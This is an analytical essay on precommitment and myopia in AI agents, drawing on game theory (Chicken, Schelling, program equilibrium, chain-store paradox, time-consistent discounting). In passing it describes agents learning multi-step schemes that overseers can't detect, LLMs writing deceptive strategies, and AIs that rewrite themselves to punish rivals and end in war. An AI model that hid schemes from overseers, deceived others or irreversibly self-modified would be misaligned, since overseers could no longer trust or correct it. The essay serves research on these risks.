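# Whether short-sighted AI agents have reason to precommit

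## What are precommitment and myopia?

Precommitment means removing one of one's own later options, or attaching a penalty to it, usually to change how others who see this will act. A general who burns the bridge behind his army has precommitted, because his troops can no longer retreat and an enemy who knows that must expect a fight. Myopia, or short-sightedness, means giving little or no weight to consequences beyond some point in the near future. Economists use the word for people who save too little for old age, and AI researchers use it for agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal or reward.

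An agent that precommits gives up something now for a benefit that comes later, when another agent backs down. A myopic agent doesn't count the later benefit, so it seems to have no reason to precommit. Some people in AI safety worry that advanced AI systems will rush to bind themselves before their rivals can. The argument bears on this worry because developers often train AI systems on short stretches of activity and reward them only for what happens inside each one, which could make the systems myopic.

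### Chicken and the steering wheel

Game theorists usually explain precommitment with the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. In the table below, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

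B's best response is the choice that gives B the highest payoff given what A does. If A is going to swerve, B should go straight and get 4 instead of 3. If A is going to go straight, B should swerve and get 1 instead of 0. So the game has two stable outcomes in which one driver yields and the other doesn't, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. There is also a third stable outcome, in which each driver goes straight half the time at random and they crash one time in four. It is stable because swerving and going straight both have an average payoff of 2 against such an opponent, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy.

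Now suppose A unscrews the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A has one option fewer, but B now knows that A's car will go straight. B can get 1 for swerving or 0 for going straight, so B swerves and A gets 4. Economists call this A's Stackelberg payoff, which is what a player gets by committing first to its best action when the other player best-responds.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this into a theory. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His subject was binding oneself to influence someone else, though people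 also bind themselves to resist their own later temptations, as a smoker does by telling all his friends that he is quitting.

His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher achieves nothing, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller can work this out too, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale will accept it.

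For a precommitment to work, the sacrifice has to be irreversible, or at least hard to reverse. Schelling noticed that the seller could undo the buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A driver who throws away the steering wheel has the same problem if the other driver knows there is a spare under the seat.

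The other side also has to learn of the commitment before making its own. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. When a buyer and seller bargain face to face there, the first to make a firm offer wins. When they bargain by letter, each is bound on signing, but the other doesn't find out until the letter arrives. Both may therefore sign incompatible offers before either letter is delivered, and then there is no sale. The equivalent in Chicken is both drivers throwing out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it.

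This risk can outweigh the benefit of throwing out the wheel. Suppose A must decide without knowing whether B has already thrown, and that two drivers who both keep their wheels will both swerve. Let q be the chance that B has already thrown. With the payoffs in the table, throwing pays A 4(1 − q), because A gets 4 if B can still yield and 0 otherwise. Keeping the wheel pays 3(1 − q) + q, because A gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if only A does. Throwing is therefore better only when q is below one half.

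Schelling called a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other party can see it and understand what it means. In a game of chicken, throwing away your steering wheel won't make the other driver swerve if he doesn't realise that you can no longer turn. Schelling therefore concluded that ignorance can be a bargaining strength, because threatening someone who clearly can't understand the threat is useless.

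In 1995 the economist Bagwell argued that the first player loses the advantage of committing if the second player observes the commitment with even a little error. According to *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023), his reasoning was that a second player who knows the signal may be wrong ignores it, so the outcome is the same as if both had moved at once. In Chicken, "A goes straight, B swerves" is still possible, since it was already one of the stable outcomes, but A can no longer guarantee it. If B is firmly convinced that A will swerve, B can dismiss a glimpse of a missing wheel as a trick of the light and drive on, and A, foreseeing this, keeps the wheel. Other economists disputed Bagwell's conclusion. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), which models two firms choosing how much to produce, finds that the firm that moves first keeps an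 advantage when the error is small enough. That result seems more believable for real bargaining, where few people treat a slightly unclear signal as worthless.

### Five things called myopia

"Precommitment" has a fairly settled meaning, but "myopia" does not. *Myopia*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the AI discussion, covers any short-sightedness in planning. The extreme case is an agent that counts only immediate rewards. Writers have used the word for at least five different traits, and an agent can have any one of them without the others. An agent that stands to receive a reward of 10 four steps from now can illustrate the differences.

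In the textbook sense, myopia means steep discounting. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 10 that is four steps away counts today for 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6. With a factor of 0, it counts for nothing. With any factor above 0, the weight never reaches 0, so a large enough distant reward can still change what the agent does now.

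The agent's reward may instead stop at the end of an episode, the stretch of actions that share a reward in training, such as a single game of chess. If our agent's episode ends two steps from now, the 10 falls outside it and doesn't count. The agent can still be patient within the episode. A chess program that gives up its queen for a checkmate thirty moves later isn't short-sighted in any ordinary sense, though it gives no weight to the next game. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone reserve "myopic" for agents that discount future reward heavily, and treat the division of a task into episodes as a separate question.

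An agent's horizon, H, is the number of steps, counting the present one, whose rewards it takes into account. With H = 3, the agent counts this step and the next two. A constant horizon moves forward with the agent, so the reward of 10, which is too far off to matter today, will count in full two steps from now. An agent with a fixed lifetime instead has a horizon that ends at a set date and shrinks as the date approaches. If the reward of 10 arrives after that date, this agent never takes it into account. The agent with the moving horizon will later want things that it now disregards, which raises the separate question of whether it would bind its later choices.

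Poor foresight differs from myopia. An agent with poor foresight values the later reward of 10 in full but fails to predict it. Similarly, a weak chess player wants to win as much as a grandmaster does but is worse at seeing how the game will unfold. More computing power or a better model of the world would help such an agent, but not one that predicts the later reward perfectly and gives it no weight.

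The remaining usage of "myopia" concerns other agents and has little to do with time. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) starts from the standard way of calculating a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A player's strategy affects its payoff directly, through the player's actions, and indirectly, because other players who know the strategy adjust to it. In the calculation, each player maximises its payoff while treating the others' behaviour as fixed, and so ignores the indirect effect. Demski calls this a kind of myopia, and notes that a driver can win at Chicken by going straight more often than in the equilibrium.

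The payoffs above support his claim. If both drivers choose by coin toss, each averages 2. If B instead knows that A's policy is to go straight 60% of the time, B averages 1.8 by swerving and 1.6 by going straight, so B swerves and A averages 3.6. An agent that ignores how others react to its policy will never discover this advantage, however far ahead it looks. It might still throw out a steering wheel, since that is an ordinary act with a visible effect on the other driver. Demski had grouped several such cases under the name "partial agency", but thought the grouping very crude.

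### How an agent was trained and how it decides

All of these describe how an agent chooses, not how its developers trained it. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) distinguishes myopic training, which rewards each action only for its near-term results, from myopic cognition, which is a property of the trained agent's own decision-making. Xu and Hubinger think myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and they concede that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

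One reason for the gap is that training acts on behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in ten-minute shifts. A robot that aims only to finish the current shift's deliveries and one that aims to get parcels delivered for the next century may drive the same routes and earn the same reward. They could behave differently if they had to choose between this shift and the next hundred years.

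Xu and Hubinger give the example of a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximises reward and counts only the present episode will press it. An agent that refrains may be far-sighted, giving up reward now to have more later, or it may simply have the goal of not pressing buttons and give no thought to the next episode. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so an observer can't infer an agent's horizon from its behaviour without knowing its goal. They also describe agents that refrain because of how they reason about other agents like themselves.

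The mismatch can also run the other way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a training method that combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward. The method is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step schemes that earn high reward and that human overseers can't detect. It trains the agent to do well on its current step, but the approval the agent earns for that step can reflect the overseer's judgement of where the step leads. A short-sighted agent trained this way might make a binding promise whose benefits lie far off, because its patient overseer approves of the promise today.

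### The argument that AIs will race to commit

The worry about AI systems comes from *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). It concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and therefore ignore how they came to face their options. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to credible threats unless they fear that doing so will invite many more. When two of them meet and only one has already committed, that one dictates terms to the other, as in Chicken. Each therefore wants to commit as early as it can.

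The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond, so "early" doesn't refer to clock time here. Kokotajlo adds that such agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless, which means following the policy they would have chosen in advance, whatever they have learned since. He likens this to making a great many commitments at once.

The danger is the same as in Schelling's crossed letters, but on a much larger scale. In Kokotajlo's example, two powerful AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they settle on different definitions of bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two textbook formulas for dividing a gain fairly, and they can give different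 answers. When the AIs meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that being clever wouldn't necessarily protect agents from this race. They would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing sooner, while it still knows little. He also gives reasons to expect the problem to be worse among AIs than among people. An AI might gain lifelong resolve just by changing its code, whereas a person can't do so at will. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, and concern for their reputation may restrain them less. He described these as strong claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but a year later he added that he thought the problem was among the most important things to be thinking about. Others have since replied that sufficiently capable AIs could solve it.

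The argument requires that agents can bind themselves and that their rivals will give way when they do. Self-modifying software might well meet the first condition, as long as rivals can inspect and understand the modification. The second matters because, in a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel guarantees a crash if the other driver never swerves.

Precommitment also requires agents that value what happens later. Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist doesn't settle whether they do, because an agent can choose entirely by consequences and still count only those of the next ten minutes. In his example, two AIs bind themselves many years before they meet, so any concession they hope to win from each other is at least that far off. An agent with a shorter horizon would give up its freedom for nothing it values. Would such an agent ever bind itself, and how soon would the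 other side have to back down to make that worthwhile?

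## When does binding oneself pay within a short horizon?

A commitment has an immediate downside, may win the agent a concession, and may hurt the agent later. Whether the agent chooses to bind itself depends on which of these effects fall within its horizon.

Let c be the immediate cost of binding. Let g be the gain when the other side backs down, and d the number of steps until that happens. Let L be the expected loss that the commitment brings later, meaning the size of the loss times its probability, and e the number of steps until it arrives. The agent multiplies anything k steps away by a weight, w(k). When k is smaller than the horizon H, w(k) is the discount factor raised to the power k. Otherwise it is zero. Binding pays if

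w(d) × g > c + w(e) × L

This condition and the worked examples that go with it are simple arithmetic, and don't come from a published model.

Suppose a program that sells goods doesn't discount future payoffs and can spend 0.5 to lock its minimum price. A buyer who sees the lock accepts the seller's price at the next step, which is worth 1 to the seller. Five steps from now, the seller has a 30% chance of meeting a buyer with a lock of its own. The lost sale would cost the seller 10, so the expected loss is 3.

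| Horizon | What the seller counts | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the cost | −0.5 | declines |
| 3 | the cost and the gain | +0.5 | binds |
| 10 | the cost, the gain and the loss | −2.5 | declines |

Any horizon from 2 to 5 leads to the same choice as 3, and any horizon above 5 leads to the same choice as 10. A short horizon can therefore make an agent too ready to bind itself. If a developer cut the seller's horizon from 10 to 3, hoping to make it less aggressive, the program would make a commitment it had previously declined. This choice is correct under the program's own objective, which gives the lost sale no weight, but its owner still bears the loss. If the loss came early and the gain late, a short-sighted seller would instead turn down commitments that were worth making.

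Steep discounting doesn't work quite like a cut-off. In this example, a seller that discounts but has no cut-off declines to bind itself at every discount factor, because any factor high enough for the gain to cover the cost also gives too much weight to the loss. If the cost falls to 0.3, there is again a middle range in which the seller binds itself. It does so at a discount factor of 0.5, where the gain counts for 0.5 and the loss for about 0.09. It declines at 0.2, where the gain counts for too little, and at 0.9, where the loss counts for too much.

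### The cost of lost flexibility

Even without a clash with another committed agent, an agent can lose later because circumstances change and it can no longer use the option it gave up. A firm that builds a large factory early may scare off a competitor, but it is stuck with the factory if demand falls.

Schelling's house buyer, who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, faces the same trade-off. Suppose he would pay $18,000 without the bet, and there is a chance p that a second bidder offers $19,000. If no one else bids, the bet raises his profit from $2,000 to $4,000. If someone does, the bet makes him give up a house he could have bought for just over $19,000, at a profit of almost $1,000. The bet is worth making if p is below two thirds.

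Much of the harm from lost flexibility tends to come late, because a longer commitment leaves more time for such surprises. Suppose the seller still has a cost of 0.5 and a gain of 1 at the next step, but faces an expected loss of 0.1 at every future step instead of the single large loss. A seller with a horizon of 2 counts one of those losses and binds itself. With a horizon of 5 it counts four and still binds itself. At 6 it is indifferent, and beyond that it declines. If the commitment expires after three steps, the losses total only 0.3, and binding is the right choice for every seller whose horizon includes the gain. An expiry date therefore removes the disagreement between the short-sighted seller and its far-sighted owner, provided that three steps are enough to win the concession.

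### How soon each device pays

The delay d depends largely on how an agent binds itself.

| Device | When the other side can give way | Shortest horizon that counts the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an option in plain view | at its next move | 2 |
| An enforceable contract | during the same deal | 2 or a little more |
| Source code that the other side can read | in the same encounter | 2 |
| A reputation | in later encounters | up to the next encounter |
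| Self-modification | when a rival arrives who can inspect it | possibly very long |

Throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken is the quickest of these commitments, and software can make the same kind of commitment. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that carries out its terms automatically. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models such a contract as cutting branches off the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. In this model, giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to letting that player commit first and collect the Stackelberg payoff. The player receives that payoff within the same game, so it doesn't need to care about any later one.

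AI agents can already use contracts in this way. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of language models in a board game where each player holds chips of one colour and often needs the other to pay for some of its moves. When the players could only promise to pay, on average they failed to make 32% of the promised payments. In another version, they negotiated a contract before the first move, and software then made the payments. Their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

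Contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted during play, did worse than contracts in code. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 46% of the time with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract in code. Wyse and colleagues also warn that precise contracts may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome, which is the flexibility problem again.

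The contracts in these experiments mostly solved a problem of trust, and the results don't show models using commitment to dictate terms. On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The models were mid-sized or older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger negotiators might use the same contracts more ruthlessly.

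Self-modification is among the slowest forms of commitment to bring a benefit when no rival is present yet. An AI that rewrites itself never to yield to threats spends effort and loses flexibility immediately, but gains nothing until someone considers threatening it, which in Kokotajlo's example takes many years. If a rival is already present and can inspect the new code, the AI can benefit as soon as the rival's next move, and the change works like any other disclosure of source code.

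### Program equilibrium

Players who will never meet again can use source code to support a commitment. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed this for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. So in a single round, both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 2.

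In Tennenholtz's version, each player hands in a program that will make the choice, and each program can read the other's text. He proposed a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ. When both players hand in this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player hands in a different program, such as one that always defects, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is stable, and Tennenholtz called it a program equilibrium.

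Threats usually depend on the victim retaliating in a later round. Here the punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so an agent that cares only about this encounter has as much reason to submit the program as one that cares about the next century, as long as the result arrives within its horizon.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In Chicken, both drivers could submit a program that swerves if the two programs' texts match and goes straight otherwise. Each would get 3, and neither would have reason to switch to a different program, because a driver who did would get at most 1.

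The theorem allows many stable outcomes, and the players have to agree on one. Suppose driver A submits the program just described, while B submits one designed to make A swerve and let B go straight. Each program goes straight if the other's text differs from its own, so the cars crash. Schelling's buyer and seller could similarly bind themselves to incompatible offers by letter.

Comparing texts is also brittle. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two such programs would defect against each other merely because one was in C++ and the other in Python. Later designs instead look at what the opponent will do. One of them, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot both cooperate if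 the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since provided computer-checked proofs of how such programs behave.

A simpler alternative is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 10%, a chain of simulations within simulations ends after ten levels on average. A program that always defects would then meet unconditional cooperation one time in ten and average 1.2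 with the payoffs above, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

All these designs require the players to see the code and trust that it is the code that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the ways this can fail: the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or the owner may change it after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues studied the first problem by giving each program only a belief about its opponent, such as one it might form by questioning a system whose internals it can't see. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation, and with no transparency the game was the same as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

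Readable code can still mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models writing programs for games of this sort produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A reputation for toughness works more slowly, because the agent accepts a loss from fighting today so that others will leave it alone tomorrow. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used a story about a chain of shops to show that this can fail even for an agent that values tomorrow as much as today. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells the story. The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one competitor decides whether to open a shop. The competitors decide in turn, and everyone sees what has happened so far. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns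 1 elsewhere. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

In town 20, the chain has no later competitors to deter. It would get 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it shares, and the last competitor, who can work this out, enters. In town 19, a price war can't change what will happen in town 20, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every competitor enters, the chain never fights, and it earns 40 in all. Selten called this a paradox because fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest looks much more sensible. Trockel calculates that if the chain fought the first seven entrants and thereby kept out the next nine, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone.

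The chain in this story values a profit in town 20 as much as one in town 1, so it isn't short-sighted. A reputation for toughness fails to deter its rivals because everyone knows which town is last. An AI agent whose rewards stop at the end of an episode would be in the same position if its rivals knew its payoffs and when the episode ended. It would have no reason to look tough in its last encounter, and therefore none in the one before.

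A chain with a constant horizon, even a very short one, can keep up a reputation where Selten's patient chain couldn't. Suppose a chain faces an endless row of towns, one step apart, and has a constant horizon of 2, so it counts only the present town and the next. Suppose also that competitors stay out as long as the chain has never shared a market, and enter once it has. If a competitor enters anyway, fighting gives the chain 0 in the present town and 5 in the next, while sharing gives it 2 in each. The chain fights, because 5 is more than 4. This result depends on the towns being close together. If they were ten steps apart, the chain would need a horizon of 11. It also depends on the competitors' expectations, since fighting is pointless if they will enter whatever the chain does.

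Hiding a game's end date isn't enough to sustain a reputation. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before a deadline from one with the same chance of ending after every round. As a deadline approaches, the time that could remain shrinks to nothing, so backward induction from the last possible round still applies. If the chance of ending is constant, players face the same future however long the game has lasted.

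Patience then matters again, because heavy discounting makes a repeated game almost the same as a single round. In Rasmusen's example, two players each get 5 per round while they cooperate, and one who betrays the other gets 10 once and nothing afterwards, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.4 for the chain with endless towns and no cut-off.

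The chain has other ways out of the paradox. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that reputation works again if the competitors even slightly suspect that the chain enjoys fighting. A faster alternative to reputation is an unbreakable contract to fight every entrant. If the competitors saw the chain sign one, they would all stay out, starting with the first. A real firm might come close to this by building spare capacity or paying its managers to fight.

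Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996) tested that idea in a model where the chain may be able to commit, and the competitors see its plan with a small chance of error. The commitment became useless and every competitor entered. This extends Bagwell's argument to a series of encounters, and the same doubt about real bargaining applies. Adolph and Wolfstetter also ruled out commitments to act at random, and acknowledged that allowing them might restore some of the value of commitment.

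*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fast and slow devices. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. On a scale where 0% is what everyone gets if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate, the models averaged 7% with no device. Among the fast devices, contracts raised the average to 80%, and handing the decision to a mediator with a published plan raised it to 70%. Among the slow ones, playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 59%, and playing with changing partners who could see one another's records raised it to 32%, or 23% with more detailed records.

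The ranking fits the idea that fast devices are easier to use, but it isn't evidence that the models were short-sighted. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be stable under all of these devices, although those that depend on further rounds need such rounds to be likely enough. They also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. A short-sighted player should cooperate less as that chance falls, yet the models that relied on reputation tended to cooperate more. These models may have been bad at using the records.

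## Would a short-sighted agent bind its own later choices?

An agent with no rivals may still want to bind itself, like a smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of research on how people weigh the present against the future, distinguishes this motive from the wish to influence others. Whether a short-sighted agent has this motive depends on how its horizon moves as time passes.

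Strotz (1955) began the subject with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over some period, draws up the best plan, and is free to revise it later. The person will usually drop the plan, even if all his forecasts come true, when the weight he gives a pleasure depends on how far off it is. Strotz's example was drinking champagne next 26 September. The champagne keeps the same weight all year if he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday. But if its weight depends on how far off the day is, the weight rises as the day approaches, and the money he set aside in spring may look too little in September.

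A person who doesn't notice that his preferences change over time keeps making plans and abandoning them. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, and economists now call him "naive". A "sophisticated" person does notice, and can precommit. If he has no way to precommit, he can choose the best plan that he will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz himself precommitted by choosing to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, even though this meant losing interest.

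### When an agent's later selves agree

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which agents can come to want to abandon their own earlier plans. Their agents act in steps, collect a reward at each step, and may weigh the future differently as they age. Write w(s, t) for the weight that an agent at step s gives to a reward arriving at step t. The weights are time-consistent if, in every possible environment and after every history, the same policy is best by the weights of every step up to that point. If an agent with such weights plans at step 1 to do something at step 5, it will still want to do it then.

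They proved that weights are time-consistent exactly when, for each step s, there is a number α such that

w(s, t) = α × w(1, t) for every t from s onwards

An agent is sure to keep the same ranking of plans only if the weights it uses later are proportional to the ones it started with. Proportional weights multiply the score of every plan by the same factor α, so the ranking can't change. With any other weights, there is some choice over which the agent will change its mind. Suppose that at step 1 it gives a reward at step 8 twice the weight of one at step 9, but that by step 8 it weighs them equally. If it can have 10 at step 8 or 15 at step 9, it will plan at step 1 to take the 10, but at step 8 it will wait for the 15.

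| Weight given to a reward at | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting, seen from step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Geometric discounting, seen from step 2 | – | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fixed lifetime of 3, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed lifetime of 3, seen from step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant horizon of 2, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
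| Constant horizon of 2, seen from step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Geometric discounting passes the test because it uses a single discount factor. With a factor of 1/2, for example, every weight doubles from step 1 to step 2. A fixed lifetime passes because its weights don't change. A constant horizon fails because the agent gives step 3 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't give 1.

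Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind when the weight on a reward depends only on its delay. His result does not apply to an agent with a fixed lifetime, because the weights then depend on the date. Partly for this reason, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) gave their AI agents a fixed lifetime in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

### The agent that waits forever

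An agent with a constant horizon can do very badly. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward once, whenever it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, rising towards 1 but never reaching it. At step 1, an agent with a two-step horizon (H = 2) compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The reward is always larger at the next step, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing.

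This agent is naive, because it assumes each time that its next self will carry out the plan. It wouldn't give up anything for a device to enforce the plan, since it sees no need for one.

If the agent foresees at step 1 that its next self will wait, leaving that self free is worth nothing to the agent, because anything collected after step 2 lies beyond its horizon. It can take 1/2 now or force its next self to take the 2/3. If forcing reduces its reward by c, the agent ends up with 2/3 − c, which is better than 1/2 as long as c is less than 1/6. The 1/6 limit is simple arithmetic and doesn't come from Lattimore and Hutter, although they do mention that an agent which expects to become short-sighted may gain by giving up some reward to precommit. Foresight alone raises the agent's reward from nothing to 1/2, and commitment adds at most another 1/6.

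Lattimore and Hutter analyse the sophisticated agent by treating its selves as players in a game. Each step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action but scores the whole outcome by its own weights. A solution is a policy that no self would want to depart from at its own step, whatever has happened before, given what the other selves will do. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and at least one exists under the paper's assumptions.

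In one example, an agent can take a reward of 4 immediately and stop, or take 1 and choose again at step 2. It can then take 3 and stop, or take 1 and get 3 more at step 3. The agent's first self, which chooses at step 1, weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. It scores stopping at once as 8, stopping at step 2 as 5, and continuing to step 3 as 9. But the second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. It scores stopping as 9 and continuing as 6, so it would stop. The first self foresees this and takes the 4. This is consistent planning in Strotz's sense, and the first self scores the result one point lower than the plan it would have enforced if it could.

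The waiting game is harder, because it has two solutions. In one, the odd-numbered selves take the reward and the even-numbered selves wait, so the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the roles are reversed and the agent gets 2/3 at step 2. Both are stable, because a self should take the reward if it expects the next self to wait, and should wait if it expects the next self to take it.

The first self would rather have 2/3, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it can choose that solution by waiting, because it moves first. If it could rely on this, it would give up nothing for commitment, because its next self would take the 2/3 anyway. It would therefore give up as much as 1/6 only if it believes the next self will wait. That belief is plausible, because at step 2 the next self can reason as the first did and wait in the hope of 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter note that researchers have hardly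 studied how selves would settle on one solution, and they see this as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

### Which horizons create the motive

An agent with H = 1 takes the 1/2 at once. It gives no weight to anything its next self does, so it would give up nothing to control that self's choices. This holds even though the agent fails the test of proportional weights, because step 2 has no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. A disagreement between selves is a reason for binding only if the earlier self cares how it turns out.

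With a constant horizon of 2 or more, the present self cares about some of the steps at which later selves will choose, but those selves also count steps that the present self ignores. In the waiting game, a longer horizon strengthens the motive to bind later choices. If an agent expects all its later selves to keep waiting, it would give up as much as 1/4 to guarantee getting 3/4 at step 3 when H = 3, and up to about 0.41 when H = 10.

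The motive to precommit disappears again when the agent's lifetime is fixed. If that lifetime ends after step 5, the agent plans from the start to collect 5/6 at step 5, and it still prefers that plan at every later step.

| Agent | What it does without a binding device | What it would pay at step 1 for one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon of 1 | takes 1/2 at step 1 | nothing |
| Constant horizon of 2, naive | never takes the reward | nothing |
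| Constant horizon of 2, expecting its next self to wait | takes 1/2 at step 1 | up to 1/6 |
| Fixed lifetime of 5 steps | takes 5/6 at step 5 | nothing |
| Geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9 | takes 3/4 at step 3 | nothing |

An AI agent whose rewards stop at the end of an episode is like the agent with a fixed lifetime. It may go on to a new episode in which new rewards count, but beforehand it gives those rewards no weight so, like the agent with H = 1, it has no reason to bind its later choices. A planner with a constant horizon does have a reason to bind its later choices.

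Such planners are common, especially in game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare among them in practice, presumably because few strategic games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting. They also prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans if its weights change little from step to step. Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and ignores everything 50 or more steps away. Without that cutoff, a reward just beyond its horizon would have a weight of only about 0.005, so its present self would lose little if a later self took that reward into account.

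A moving horizon can also make an agent regret commitments it has made against others. The program that locks its minimum price, for example, has a horizon of 3 and ignores an expected loss of 3 that is five steps off. If that horizon is constant, the loss falls within it three steps later, and the program would then pay up to 3 to undo the lock. If the program's lifetime instead ended after three steps, it would never regret the lock. Strotz expected this kind of regret, because a commitment that nobody later wanted to escape would have had no purpose.

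### Does foreseeing tomorrow's horizon remove the problem?

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, raise a difficulty with sophisticated agents that have a moving horizon. Their investors measure risk over a period such as the coming year, because longer forecasts are nearly impossible, and roll that period forward as time passes. To work out what he will do tomorrow, a sophisticated investor has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's, so he may as well count that extra day now. The same argument applies to each later day, until his horizon reaches into the distant future and the problem of a moving horizon has more or less disappeared. Cohen and Elliott therefore study only naive investors.

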